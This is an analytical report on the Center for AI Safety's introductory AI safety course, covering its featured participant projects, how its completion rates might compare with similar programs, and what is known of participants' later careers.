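The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has published only two short descriptions of the project. In its 2024 announcement, it emphasized what participants would get out of the project, such as support for their next steps. On its page of featured projects, it says that participants "apply and extend course concepts". A memo on chip exports that a civil servant wrote for their own ministry would fit both descriptions. It is unclear whether CAIS would have objected to a project that fit only the first, such as a programmer's experiment that might help with a job application but had little to do with the textbook.

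CAIS has not published a word limit, required format or list of topics. It has honored both essays and experiments, so it evidently accepted either. All eight featured projects have a single author, which fits the phrase "personal project" in the announcement, though CAIS may have allowed pairs.

It is also unclear how much help participants had. CAIS mentioned facilitators for the weeks of discussion but did not say whether the groups kept meeting afterward or whether anyone advised participants on their projects. Jain (2025), in *From Scores to Trust*, credits the course's group discussions, along with weeks of reading and some experiments. Dalton used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write the stories for his experiment in *Are Reasoning Models More Moral?* He chose which AI models to test partly by what he could afford, so CAIS probably paid for little or nothing.

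An adviser would have mattered most to people who had never done research. Finding a question that fits into 20 hours is hard, and a beginner can easily spend the first 10 hours on one that is too big.

### Judging and the certificate

CAIS named some projects "best projects" and gave others "honorable mentions". It has not published who the judges were, what they looked for or how many projects they read. It features no projects from the 2024 or winter 2025 cohorts.

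It is unclear whether CAIS graded every project. Alexander mentioned graded projects in his notice for the first run, but CAIS did not mention grades in its announcement. He may have had better information, or he may have used "graded" loosely to mean any kind of feedback. Grading would have taken 80 hours if all 240 participants in the first cohort had handed in a project and each project had taken 20 minutes to read and mark.

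In the October 2025 email to political scientists, Edson listed a certificate "awarded upon completion" but did not define completion. Participants probably had to attend most of the discussions and submit a project, but CAIS could have given certificates for attendance alone or required a passing grade. CAIS did not mention a certificate in the 2024 announcement, so the first cohort may not have received one.

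An employer can't tell from the certificate whether its holder did a project or how good the project was. A participant who wants to impress an employer would do better to publish the project and send a link. Still, the certificate is the only reward CAIS is known to have advertised for finishing the course.

### The eight featured projects

Five of the eight featured projects are "best projects" and three are honorable mentions. The eight include Jain's and Dalton's projects and Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, which argues against the idea that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. All three authors posted their work on their own websites, and Sharpe also posted his on the Effective Altruism Forum.

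| Cohort | Author | Project | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | Devina Jain | A confidence rubric for language model benchmarks | Best project |
| Spring 2025 | Joseph Chiarenzelli | Empowering insiders to ensure AI safety | Best project |
| Spring 2025 | Alexander Golubski | Prospects for centralizing computing power in China by 2030 | Best project |
| Spring 2025 | Nate Sharpe | The case for not building artificial general intelligence | Honorable mention |
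| Spring 2025 | Niall Dalton | Long-term ethical decisions by reasoning models | Honorable mention |
| Summer 2025 | Marshall Jiang | Gauss-Newton under adversarial attacks | Best project |
| Summer 2025 | Sachit Malik | AgentGraph, for detecting hijacked multi-agent systems | Best project |
| Summer 2025 | David Rischel | Whether AI systems reason | Honorable mention |

CAIS gives only titles and authors for the other five projects. Chiarenzelli looked at how insiders, presumably employees of AI companies, could do more to keep AI safe. Golubski examined whether China might concentrate its computing power for AI. Jiang studied Gauss-Newton optimization, a method of fitting a model to data, under adversarial attack, which usually means inputs designed to make a model fail. Malik's AgentGraph uses a graph, a network of points and links, to detect when an attacker has diverted a group of AI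 agents from the steps they should follow. Rischel asked what is at stake in the debate over "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models as systems that string likely words together without understanding them. It is unclear whether any of the five became a paper.

### Jain's rubric for AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Jain begins with MMLU, a benchmark Hendrycks created with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86% and Claude 3 later scored 90%, and Jain asks whether the increase was real progress or statistical noise. As an engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise, Jain had designed a checklist for deciding whether simulated miles predicted safety on real roads. AI benchmarks raise much the same problem, since they use artificial tasks in place of real ones and can never cover every situation.

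The new rubric has ten criteria, each worth zero to three points. Jain tested seven of them. Some of the others depend on information that only AI companies have, such as whether test questions leaked into a model's training data.

For the trial, Jain tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 300 questions from MMLU, then on three altered versions with the questions paraphrased, the text slightly garbled or the wrong answers shuffled. Its score fell by at most two percentage points, which suggests that it did not depend on the exact wording. Scores on scientific and technical subjects differed from the rest by four or five points. The benchmark did worst on difficulty, because about 80% of the questions were too easy to help distinguish between strong models.

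Jain also estimated how much of a score could be luck, by drawing 1,000 new samples from the model's results and seeing how much the score moved. The confidence interval was 7.5 points wide, so a rise from 87% to 90% could be noise. The textbook formula for a 95% interval gives nearly the same answer:

width ≈ 2 × 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. With *p* = 0.87 and *n* = 300, the width is 7.6 points. Jain's sample was about 2% of MMLU, so the full benchmark has roughly 15,000 questions, which gives a width of 1.1 points. On the full test, a rise from 86% to 90% is far too big to be sampling luck, though leaked questions or different prompting could still explain it. Jain's low mark for statistical power applies to the 300-question sample, and MMLU itself deserves a better one.

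The result on difficulty has a similar problem. Jain treated GPT-4.1's answers to the original and altered questions as if they came from four models of different ability. Finding out which questions separate strong models from weak ones would have required testing several models, since another strong model might get a question wrong even if GPT-4.1 gets it right every time.

Jain proposes a shorter test for everyday use, with 300 to 500 questions that some models pass and others fail. Dropping the questions that every model gets right makes sense, since they can't affect a ranking. But Jain also wants an interval no wider than two points. By the formula, that requires over 4,000 questions at 87% accuracy and more than 9,000 at 50%, and removing the easy questions would lower scores toward 50%.

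Jain presents the work as preliminary, describing the thresholds for each criterion as starting points and the findings as "directional signals". The post is dated May 6, 2025, three days before the spring cohort ended, but it cites a website as it stood on May 30, so the work continued for at least a few weeks after the course. Jain also published the code and invited others to help improve it. Jain hoped the rubric would be an established way to evaluate benchmarks by 2026, which was ambitious for something that began as a course project.

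CAIS gave one of its top awards to a project that criticized the CAIS director's own benchmark.

### Sharpe's essay on not building AGI

Nate Sharpe wrote that he had "a nagging thought" after the 12-week course: people argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and whether anyone can control it, but much less about whether to build it at all. Sharpe defines AGI as AI that matches the smartest humans in nearly every field, can act on its own for more than a month, runs at least five times as fast as a person, and is cheap and easy to copy. He thinks humanity should not build it until people are far more confident that it would be safe.

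Sharpe blames the race toward AGI on competition, money, military ambition and the belief that technological progress is inevitable. This race resembles the developers' game in chapter 7. He also uses CAIS's four categories of risk, so the course clearly influenced the essay. He adds his own criticism of several optimistic writers, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who he thinks assume that someone will solve the hardest problems along the way.

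Sharpe offers five cases of restraint to counter the claim that nobody can stop a technology. States banned biological weapons, agreed in 1963 to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In 1975, biologists who had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines. Many countries banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep.

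Sharpe concedes that the comparisons are imperfect. Atmospheric tests had no commercial value, and the superpowers moved their testing underground. A nuclear weapon in orbit is fairly easy to detect, whereas a dangerous AI system uses the same chips and data as a useful one. These differences weaken his case more than he admits. Five examples are enough to refute the claim that restraint never works, but none involved giving up a product that companies expected to be worth trillions of dollars.

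Sharpe's proposals are milder than the title suggests. He wants governments to agree now on which warning signs should trigger a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI later. He does not think an immediate pause is feasible, or quite warranted yet. In the meantime, developers could follow a proposal by Anthony Aguirre and avoid systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Sharpe's example of a safe combination is a language model such as GPT-4, which he calls intelligent and general but not autonomous. He wrote this in early 2025, and the description is harder to defend now that language models routinely work as agents.

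Sharpe also wants talks between the United States and China, mandatory safety evaluations, and protection for whistleblowers. The whole plan depends on stopping important countries or companies from defecting, but he jokingly leaves how to do this "as an exercise for the reader".

Sharpe posted the essay on the forum within about a day of the end of the spring cohort. It summarized Carl Shulman's arguments against an early pause, and Shulman soon commented that it had left out the most important one. He argued that if the United States slows down alone, its rivals will catch up, and the closer race will leave less room for safety work just when the systems become dangerous. He compared this to nuclear disarmament, saying that he supports treaties to reduce nuclear weapons but would oppose NATO destroying all of its own at once.

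The director of PauseAI US criticized the essay from the other side. She thought campaigners should demand a pause now, because calling it unrealistic helps make it so. Sharpe agreed with Shulman that a pause is useful only if universal, and asked whether he should add the missing argument to the post.

Sharpe published his essay, and probably few other participants received such well-informed feedback on their projects. It would have been more useful earlier. During his final review, he discovered that other people had made many of the same points on the same forum years before, and he said so at the top of the essay. An adviser who knew the field could have told him this in the first week.

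### Dalton's test of ethical decisions

Niall Dalton asked whether reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer, make different ethical choices from models that answer immediately. He expected reasoning models to be more strategic. Dalton does not mention the course in his post, but the post almost certainly describes his featured project, because his research question closely matches the project's title.

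He built six stories, each with up to three levels of decisions and partly random outcomes. In one, an undercover agent among extremists has to take part in atrocities or risk exposure. In another, someone has found a cure for a treatment that keeps a violent alien species from reproducing, and the model has to decide whether to share the cure.

Dalton ran each story 30 times with each of five models, for a total of 900 runs. He scored the outcomes by three moral standards: utilitarianism (the greatest total good), virtue theory (good character) and the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle (priority for the worst-off).

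The models behaved similarly in some stories and differed most clearly in the one about the aliens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually chose to share the cure fully and integrate the aliens, but with reasoning on it always chose to share the cure and contain them. In the undercover agent's story, the reasoning models always had the agent escape separately, whereas GPT-4o and Claude without reasoning always had the agent escape with the extremists. Dalton concluded that reasoning changes ethical choices only sometimes, and not in the predictable way he had expected.

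The main weakness is that Dalton had nothing to measure "more moral" against. He did not ask any people to make the same decisions, and he calls the values he gave the outcomes "somewhat arbitrary". People could disagree about whether containing the aliens is wiser or crueler than integrating them, so he could find out whether the models chose differently, but not which chose better.

The strongest result also came from the story that Dalton had spent the most time adjusting. He reports this himself, and there is no sign that he was trying to produce a difference. But with six stories and several pairs of models, one large difference is less surprising than it would be in a single planned comparison. A new story, written in advance and not adjusted, would be a better test.

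Only the two versions of Claude allow a direct comparison, because OpenAI's o4-mini differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. Thirty runs of one story measure how consistently a model handles that story, but they give little evidence of how it would handle another.

### Technical projects in a non-technical course

Four of the eight projects are technical (those by Jain, Dalton, Jiang and Malik), including both of the best projects from the summer cohort. The course is non-technical, but CAIS did not exclude engineers. Jain already had experience testing self-driving cars, and eight weeks of reading about safety engineering and game theory would not have taught someone without a technical background to run the same experiment.

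Technical work may also have had an advantage with the judges. A programmer can produce a tool or a table of results in 20 hours, whereas an essay on a familiar question has to compete with what experts have already written. CAIS does a lot of machine learning research, so its staff, if they were the judges, might have found technical projects easier to assess. But the judges also chose Chiarenzelli's and Golubski's policy projects as two of the three best in the spring.

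Eight winning projects are too few to show whether the judges preferred technical projects. If a quarter of all the projects were technical (an invented figure) and the judges had no preference, four or more of the eight winners would still be technical about 11% of the time. If half were technical, the expected number of technical winners would be four.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) picked the eight winners because their work stood out, so their projects are weak evidence of the quality of the rest. CAIS has not published a typical project or said how many people handed one in. If the spring and summer cohorts were each as large as the first, about one participant in 60 won. The winners make up less than 1% of the "1000+" total that CAIS gives for the course as a whole.

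Jain's project is nevertheless a good example of the outside expertise that CAIS was looking for in 2025. Jain took a method from one industry and tried it in another. An economist or a diplomat could do the same with a method from their own field. Golubski's project on China may be an example, but CAIS doesn't give the professions of the people on its list.

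## Completion and how to measure it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has not published a completion rate for any cohort of the course. None appears in its newsletters, its 2024 announcement or the course website. CAIS also does not say how many projects it received before choosing the eight it features. The latest impact report listed on its site is for 2024, so it could cover only the first cohort.

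CAIS has said how many people it taught, which may include some who dropped out, but not how many finished. In *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, Smith (2025), who manages programs at CAIS, told a mailing list of researchers that CAIS had used the book to teach "over 500 students" through the course. By then, June 27, 2025, two cohorts had finished and the third was in its first week. The first cohort had 240 students, so the other 260 or so were either all in the spring cohort or split between spring and summer, depending on whether Smith counted the new cohort. The later total of "1000+" fits the larger spring cohort better, since otherwise the winter cohort would have needed close to 500 people.

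### What counts as finishing

A completion rate depends on how organizers define completion and which group they measure it against. They might count the people who attended the last discussion, attended a set share of the meetings, submitted a project or earned a certificate. They can then divide that count by everyone they accepted, everyone who came at least once, or everyone still enrolled at the end.

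Counting who attends the last discussion is easy, but it includes a participant who missed five meetings and came back, and leaves out one who attended every week until illness kept them from the last. Requiring attendance at, say, three-quarters of the meetings is fairer, but someone has to record attendance every week. BlueDot Impact, a large provider, wrote in its review of 2023 that it was not tracking attendance when the year began. Completed projects are also easy to count, but many people may want only the reading and discussion. A certificate can be based on any of these measures, and CAIS has not published its own rules.

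The choice of whom to divide by can matter just as much. If "starters" are the people who come at least once, then:

finishers / accepted = (starters / accepted) × (finishers / starters)

Organizers who lose most people before the first meeting may need to review their application form or meeting times. If most people leave later, the course itself is a more likely cause. A completion rate based only on people still enrolled hides both kinds of loss because it excludes everyone who formally withdrew.

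CAIS could answer most questions about completion with four counts for each cohort: how many people it accepted, how many attended at least one discussion, how many attended the last one and how many submitted a project.

### AIS Collab Germany

AIS Collab Germany, a smaller program, has published nearly all of these counts. It runs weekly discussion groups on AI safety, with two to three hours of preparation a week and an optional project at the end. For summer 2024 it accepted 82 of 83 applicants. Of those accepted, 60 (73%) came at least once and 38 (46%) completed the course, so 63% of those who started finished.

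| Summer 2024 | Share of the 82 accepted | Share of the 60 starters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed, by the organizers' count (38) | 46% | 63% |
| Attended at the end (about 29) | 35% | 48% |
| Submitted a project (2) | 2% | 3% |

All the figures in the table describe the same course. AIS Collab Germany does not define completion, but completing the course cannot have required attending the last meeting. It reports that attendance began at about 78%, fell to 38% in weeks six and seven, and ended at about 48%. These must be percentages of the people who started or of some smaller group, since 78% of 82 would be 64 people, more than ever attended. So at most about 29 people attended the last meeting, and at least nine of the 38 who completed the course missed it.

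ENAIS, a European AI safety network, advertised a "63% completion rate" from previous runs when it was recruiting local groups for the summer 2025 run of AI Safety Collab, the international version of the program. It did not say who was counted. The number matches the German figure for people who started the course in summer 2024, although ENAIS may have had data from other runs. A local organizer who read it as a share of accepted applicants would have expected too many people to finish.

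The winter 2023 run went worse. AIS Collab Germany had 118 applicants and confirmed at least 95% of them, but only 63 ever attended. Thirty completed the course, or 48% of starters and 25% of applicants. Attendance fell from about 90% to 40% by week eight, and fewer than five people submitted a project. Across both runs, 55% of starters completed the course.

In the same report, AIS Collab Germany says it accepted 312 people in spring 2025, of whom 236 (76%) were "active". It treats this as an improvement on 73% the previous summer. But "active" now meant that the organizers had assigned a person to a group, whereas before it had meant that the person had attended a session. Some of the 236 may never have attended, so there may have been no improvement. The organizers left the space for completions blank.

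The program also surveyed its participants, but only 18 of 63 answered in the winter and 8 of 60 in the summer. Respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the course at about 7.8 out of 10 in the winter and 7 in the summer. AIS Collab Germany estimates that half of the winter participants and a quarter of the summer ones would not have engaged with AI safety without the program. If those shares come from the surveys, a quarter of the summer respondents is two people. People who finish a course are also more likely to fill in its last questionnaire, so the answers are probably poor evidence about those who left.

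The organizational work per person also depends on who counts as a participant. AIS Collab Germany estimates 9 to 10 hours for each person who completed the course. For the summer run, the same work comes to about six hours for each person who attended at least once.

### BlueDot Impact's alignment course

BlueDot Impact's AI Alignment course of June 2024 is the closest known comparison to the first CAIS cohort. It ran over almost the same months, with eight weekly discussions followed by about 20 hours of project work. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth discussion and 50% submitted a project. He does not say whether "participants" included people who never attended.

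| BlueDot Impact's AI Alignment course | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attended the last discussion | Not given | 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | Not given | 15% | 28% |

In both 2024 runs, more participants attended the last discussion than submitted a project, but the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 17. If everyone who submitted a project also attended the last discussion, about half of those who attended it in March submitted one, compared with three-quarters in June.

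Attendance at BlueDot Impact's alignment course fell slightly, probably because the course was a week longer, Jones thinks. According to BlueDot's *June 2024 alignment course updates*, the new session covered topics participants had asked for, such as how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. It also gave the course eight sessions, as most BlueDot courses had. The CAIS course is even longer if you count its project phase.

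More recent completion rates are hard to find. On the page for *AGI Strategy*, the course where most of its participants now start, BlueDot Impact promises a certificate to everyone who completes 25 hours of study over five days or five weeks, but gives no completion rate. The page mentions "10,000+ alumni" in one place and 12,000 people trained in another. These figures can't be used to calculate a completion rate, because BlueDot defines neither and one may be older. The organizers of the Better Futures Fellowship report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 runs of various AI safety courses, but don't say how many finished.

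### Self-paced courses

Completion rates are usually much lower in massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join in a minute and many people take alone. In an early count reported by Times Higher Education, the researcher Katy Jordan found an average completion rate of 6.8% across 29 courses; the highest was about 19%. Jordan collected the figures from news stories, university documents and presentations, so the courses may have defined completion differently.

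*Ethics-focused AI literacy course beats national completion rates*, an article from Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Texas, says completion rates of 25% to 67% are typical of MOOCs. Even the bottom of that range is above the highest rate in Jordan's count. SMU does not explain where it got the range, which may leave out people who registered but never opened the course. Jordan's figures are the safer guide for a MOOC whose completion rate is based on everyone who registered.

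The course that SMU praised had a 75% completion rate among more than 2,000 students and staff of the University of North Texas. It took three to five hours, while the CAIS course takes about 12 weeks, long enough that a participant might change jobs before finishing.

Discussion groups probably explain only part of the difference between 6.8% and BlueDot's 67%. Ruzuku, a company that hosts online courses, compared formats on its platform, where it could count completion the same way for all of them. Courses with a scheduled cohort averaged 53.4% completion, and self-paced courses with open access averaged 41.9%. People who sign up for fixed dates may be more determined to begin with, so even this 11.5-point gap could overstate the effect of having a cohort.

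### Why people drop out

The best account of why people leave a CAIS program is from ML Safety Scholars in 2022. The program received over 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students. Of those admitted, 63 (61%) graduated and 41 dropped out. Woodside listed the reasons for leaving, and a student could have more than one.

| Reason for leaving | Students |
| --- | --- |
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
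| Wanted to spend the time on other things | 12 |
| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Plagiarism | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or contacted staff | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confusion about what staff expected | 2 |
| Not specified | 6 |

Half of the 56 reasons for leaving were health, family, work or other things students wanted to do outside the program. Better lectures would not have kept most of these students, but clearer warnings about the workload might have led some not to enroll. Applicants had to confirm that they had 30 to 40 hours a week available, and many told Woodside they had assumed this was an exaggeration.

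He also blamed his own deadlines. Each assignment was due a week after the week it covered, so students put off each week's lectures and fell behind. At first he was reluctant to give extensions without a good reason such as illness, which he later thought was a mistake. He estimated that women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, but with only about 100 students the estimate is rough (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12). He suspected that offering extensions more actively would have kept more of them.

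Many applicants never start the course. In winter 2023, AIS Collab Germany lost 55 applicants before their first meeting and 33 afterward. In summer 2024, it lost 22 before and 22 after. Applying is free, and by the time the groups meet, applicants may have forgotten why they were interested. CAIS started its course between two weeks and a little over a month after the final deadline, so it may have had the same problem.

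Early activity seems to predict whether people who start a course will finish it. On Ruzuku's platform, 78% of people who finished a lesson in their first seven days completed the course, compared with 17% of those who did not. Keen people are more likely both to start early and to finish, so pushing everyone through the first lesson would not necessarily raise completion by as much as this difference suggests.

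Dropping out can also spread. Jones describes how falling attendance left some BlueDot groups so small that staff had to disband them. The remaining members then had to join groups of strangers, sometimes at a different time, which several found frustrating.

BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in the course, all of whom were still taking part in week ten. They said they kept going partly because of their group, and almost all of them did the required reading every week. BlueDot also invited several people who had left earlier, but none replied. Some of those who left may have had equally friendly groups.

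### What organizers have tried

BlueDot has had the clearest success in raising completion. The share of its participants who submitted projects rose from 36% in the March 2024 run to 50% in the June run. For the June run, BlueDot kept people in the same groups for the project phase instead of forming new ones, gave them templates for the proposal and final write-up, asked them to set weekly goals, required them to give each other feedback, and showed them good projects from earlier runs. Participants said the project sessions helped mainly by holding them to their goals. Jones does not know which changes worked, though he rules out the detailed feedback that BlueDot had tried giving on some projects. The two runs also had different participants, so some of the rise could be due to chance.

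Several people still had trouble finding the submission deadline, and some thought 20 hours was too short for a substantial project. One person BlueDot Impact interviewed had worried that the project had to involve machine learning engineering, although BlueDot also accepted essays and policy proposals. A CAIS participant with no technical background might have had the same worry.

Stipends help some people finish. ML Safety Scholars paid students $4,500 for nine weeks, and most graduates said they would not have done the program without the money. Even so, about 40% of students left. The stipend probably also encouraged cheating. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two seemed to have enrolled intending to copy every assignment.

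Organizers can also raise the completion rate by requiring less work. Students in ML Safety Scholars originally had to pass every assignment, but Woodside later let them skip two because about six would not otherwise have graduated in time. Without the change, about 57 students would have graduated, and the completion rate would have been 55% instead of 61%. He was probably right to be flexible, and those six students had still done most of a demanding program. But anyone comparing this rate with a stricter course's rate would need to know about the change.

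AIS Collab Germany recommends making exercises and projects mandatory, offering a small prize for projects and tightening the rules for certificates. It also suggests explaining the workload more clearly and asking when people are free before forming groups. Stricter rules might attract more committed people. But if the project had been mandatory in summer 2024 and nobody had behaved differently, the completion rate would have been 3% of starters instead of 63%. The program has not yet published results from any of these changes.

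Universities are working on the same problem. University of London's *Evidence-led course design* (2026) describes 12 new MOOCs with more guidance at the start, exercises that learners could apply at work, and regular feedback. The university says that engagement was higher than in its earlier courses, but doesn't say by how much. Learners can also be more engaged and still not finish a course.

### Why these rates do not fit the CAIS course

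Applying the other programs' completion rates above to the 240 participants in the first CAIS cohort gives estimates ranging from 6 people (using the share of accepted applicants in Germany who submitted a project) to 161 (using the share of BlueDot's participants who attended the last discussion). Choosing the same measure for all the programs would narrow the range, but the programs themselves also differ.

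| Program | Selection | Time | Pay for participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | Just over 100 of more than 450 | 10 weeks at 30 to 40 hours | $4,500 |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 82 of 83 | About 8 weeks at 2 to 3 hours of preparation, plus meetings | None reported |
| BlueDot Impact, June 2024 | Total not given | 8 discussions, then about 20 hours on a project | None reported |
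| CAIS course, 2024 | Not published | 13 weeks at about 5 hours | None announced |

Selection may matter most. AIS Collab Germany accepted almost everyone, including people with only a passing interest. BlueDot was more selective, at least with applicants who came through advertising. It spent £75.83 on LinkedIn advertisements per application and £227.59 per accepted application, so it must have accepted about one in three of those applicants. If CAIS was as selective as BlueDot, it probably lost fewer people before the first meeting than the German program did.

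The CAIS course takes five hours a week for about three months, and many participants have jobs, which should lower its completion rate. Unlike students in ML Safety Scholars, they lose no pay by leaving. But five hours a week is much easier to fit around a family or an illness than 40. CAIS also made the project part of the course, whereas it was optional in Germany. This could lead more people to do a project, or it could reduce the number who earn the certificate. The combined effect of these differences can't be known without data from the course itself.

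If CAIS accepted 240 people and retained participants at about the same rate as BlueDot, around 120 would have submitted projects, though 60 and 150 are also plausible.

### People who leave early

Sadki argues in *MOOC completion rates in context* that a low completion rate doesn't necessarily mean an online course for health workers has failed. In his view, a good course builds a network of colleagues who keep learning from one another, and the completion rate measures only a fraction of the course's effect.

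The argument applies to part of the CAIS course. An engineer who joins to learn how hazardous industries prevent accidents could leave after chapter 4 with what they wanted. A student might discover after a month that they don't want to work on AI safety, and avoid spending a year on it. Woodside made a similar point about ML Safety Scholars graduates who had become less interested in doing safety research, since many had joined to find out whether it suited them. In a comment on CAIS's review of 2024, one reader thanked CAIS for the course and said it had helped them understand the field, though they did not mention finishing it.

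But the argument is weaker for someone who joined to learn about governance, which comes last. It also gives organizers an excuse that is hard to check, because an attendance list can't be used to distinguish people who got what they came for from those who were bored, ill or lost. Most of the reasons students gave for leaving ML Safety Scholars sound more like problems than satisfaction, though that program was far more demanding.

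Finishing doesn't prove that someone learned the material, either. BlueDot Impact asked participants who had completed its discussions to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. They had studied it about eight weeks earlier. Most gave a vague but correct account, and few could describe how the ratings change the model. CAIS could ask its participants to explain a Nash equilibrium two months after chapter 7, including some who had left the course by then.

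## What participants did after the course

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does not appear to have published a follow-up survey of any cohort. On its home page, CAIS refers to future AI safety leaders but does not report what any of them went on to do. The available evidence is mostly about individual participants and similar programs.

### Where CAIS sent people next

On its "Take Action" page, the Center for AI Safety suggests subscribing to newsletters as the easiest step, then taking another course or doing an internship to build skills and connections, and finally getting a job that reduces risks from AI. It says the field needs people from many backgrounds, but that careers in technical research and policy are the most developed.

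Although the course is open to everyone, an economist or philosopher who finishes it has fewer obvious jobs to apply for than a programmer does, even though the textbook argues that economics and philosophy matter just as much. CAIS's AI and Society Fellowship is a possible next step for a few of them.

Anyone who follows this advice will have taken at least two programs before looking for a job, so it will be hard to tell which of them mattered.

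### Participants with a public record

The clearest known case is Alexander Golubski, whose project on China's computing power was one of the best of spring 2025. METR's staff biography *Alexander Golubski* describes a man of that name who was a Horizon AI Policy Fellow in Washington, where he researched chip export controls and Chinese AI policy. He then joined the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and has since left. The two are very probably the same person, since the name and the interest in China match.

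METR gives no dates and does not mention the course, so the fellowship could have come before, during or after it. Golubski also had a degree in Chinese studies and five years' experience building and securing cloud infrastructure, which probably helped his applications more than a 12-week introductory course.

Jain credits the course for a project, not a job. In the post on the benchmark rubric, Jain invited others to form a working group, try the rubric on more benchmarks and build it into Inspect, a software library for testing AI models. It is unclear whether any other researchers took up the rubric. If they did, that would be a real result of the course, even if Jain never changed jobs.

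Two people on the ERA Fellowship's 2025 list facilitated courses for CAIS, but neither is known to have been a participant. Patrick Fitz facilitated this course during the same summer as the fellowship, so it can't have led to his place there. Chris Leong may have facilitated the older technical course instead. He had also facilitated for BlueDot, completed three other programs and led a project at AI Safety Camp, so it is hard to say which of these got him the fellowship.

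None of the 30 fellows on the list mentions taking the course. This is weak evidence that none did, because people tend to leave introductory courses out of a short biography. Chris Clay, who collected the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 fellowship alumni for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, noticed that people were much less likely to post about the less competitive programs. A search of public profiles would therefore probably miss many people who took the CAIS course.

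### The ML Safety Scholars survey

CAIS came closest to studying outcomes with ML Safety Scholars, its technical summer program in 2022. Woodside got answers from all 63 graduates, because they had to complete an anonymous survey to receive their final stipend. The program had made AI safety seem a more important problem to 44 of them, by their own account, and a less important one to only one. Many were trying to work in the field and said the program had made them more confident in that choice. One wrote that it had "definitely altered the course of my career", and another was planning a reading group at their university.

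The survey had a 100% response rate, but it left out the 41 students who had dropped out. Among graduates, 70% came to see AI safety as more important. If none of the dropouts did, the share among everyone who either graduated or dropped out is 42%.

The survey also recorded students' plans, which are often optimistic in the last week of a program. Woodside wrote that the real test would come the following spring, when CAIS planned to ask students what they were doing and how the program had helped. No results from that follow-up survey are known, and CAIS may never have carried it out.

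By July 2023, CAIS had discontinued the program. That month it published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a model of how much research such programs produce. The paper bases its main assumptions on surveys of practitioners and the judgment of CAIS staff, and cites no follow-up of graduates. CAIS probably did not survey graduates that spring, since it would have had little reason to leave out the results.

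The model is still useful because CAIS tried to estimate the program's counterfactual effect, the difference between what students would do with the program and without it. CAIS measured this effect in "quality-adjusted research years", each equal to a year of full-time work by an average research scientist, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

CAIS first gives an invented example with 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. With the program, they would work on adversarial robustness. Without it, they would work on something of little relevance to safety, which counts as zero. The benefit is therefore:

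10 × 0.02 × (58 − 0) = 11.6 research years

If the program costs $200,000, that is 58 research years per million dollars.

For ML Safety Scholars, CAIS also adjusted for students' ability and the chance that they would leave AI, and it counted research as worth 20% less for each year of delay. It estimated that the program would add 6.4 research years for $330,000, or 19 per million dollars, compared with 340 per million for stipends that let undergraduates do safety research. The intermediate figures imply about 55 students, so CAIS expected each to add roughly six weeks of research.

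CAIS attributed the poor result mainly to the program's small effect on the relevance of students' later research. It warned that most of its assumptions were first guesses, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The model also covers only technical research, so it would exclude the work of a lawyer who took the newer course and went on to draft AI regulations.

### Results from similar programs

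Other organizations have published more about what their participants did afterward, though much of it is hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact reports that its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and many other organizations. More than 10,000 people have taken its courses, so the claim would be true even if only a few dozen of them worked at such organizations.

BlueDot has also said that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that BlueDot did not define an impactful role or say how many people it had counted. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, not including the CAIS course, and found that only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part.

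The most detailed recent figures are from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs about 120 fellows with experienced mentors. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. Its results table covers 106 respondents, about 95% of whom reported working at an AI safety organization. However, its summary gives the share as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. The table also puts about 81% at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI. Both figures in the table can be right only if at least three-quarters of the respondents are in both categories, perhaps because MATS counted people on safety teams at AI companies in both.

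MATS also asked alumni how the fellowship had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The CAIS course offers much less of the last three, because its certificate is a weak credential and its facilitators lead discussions rather than supervise months of research.

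MATS treats its results as an upper bound, since successful alumni are more likely to respond. The results are an even less reliable guide to the CAIS course, because MATS recently made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, many of whom were presumably already trying to become researchers.

### Why successful alumni prove so little

A count of people from the first CAIS cohort who now work in AI safety would include some who would have ended up there anyway. Most of the known advertisements reached people who already followed the subject, and an applicant who commits five hours a week to studying AI risk is probably already thinking about working on it. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in a passage that Thomas-Walters quotes that for this reason "you'll never know the counterfactual".

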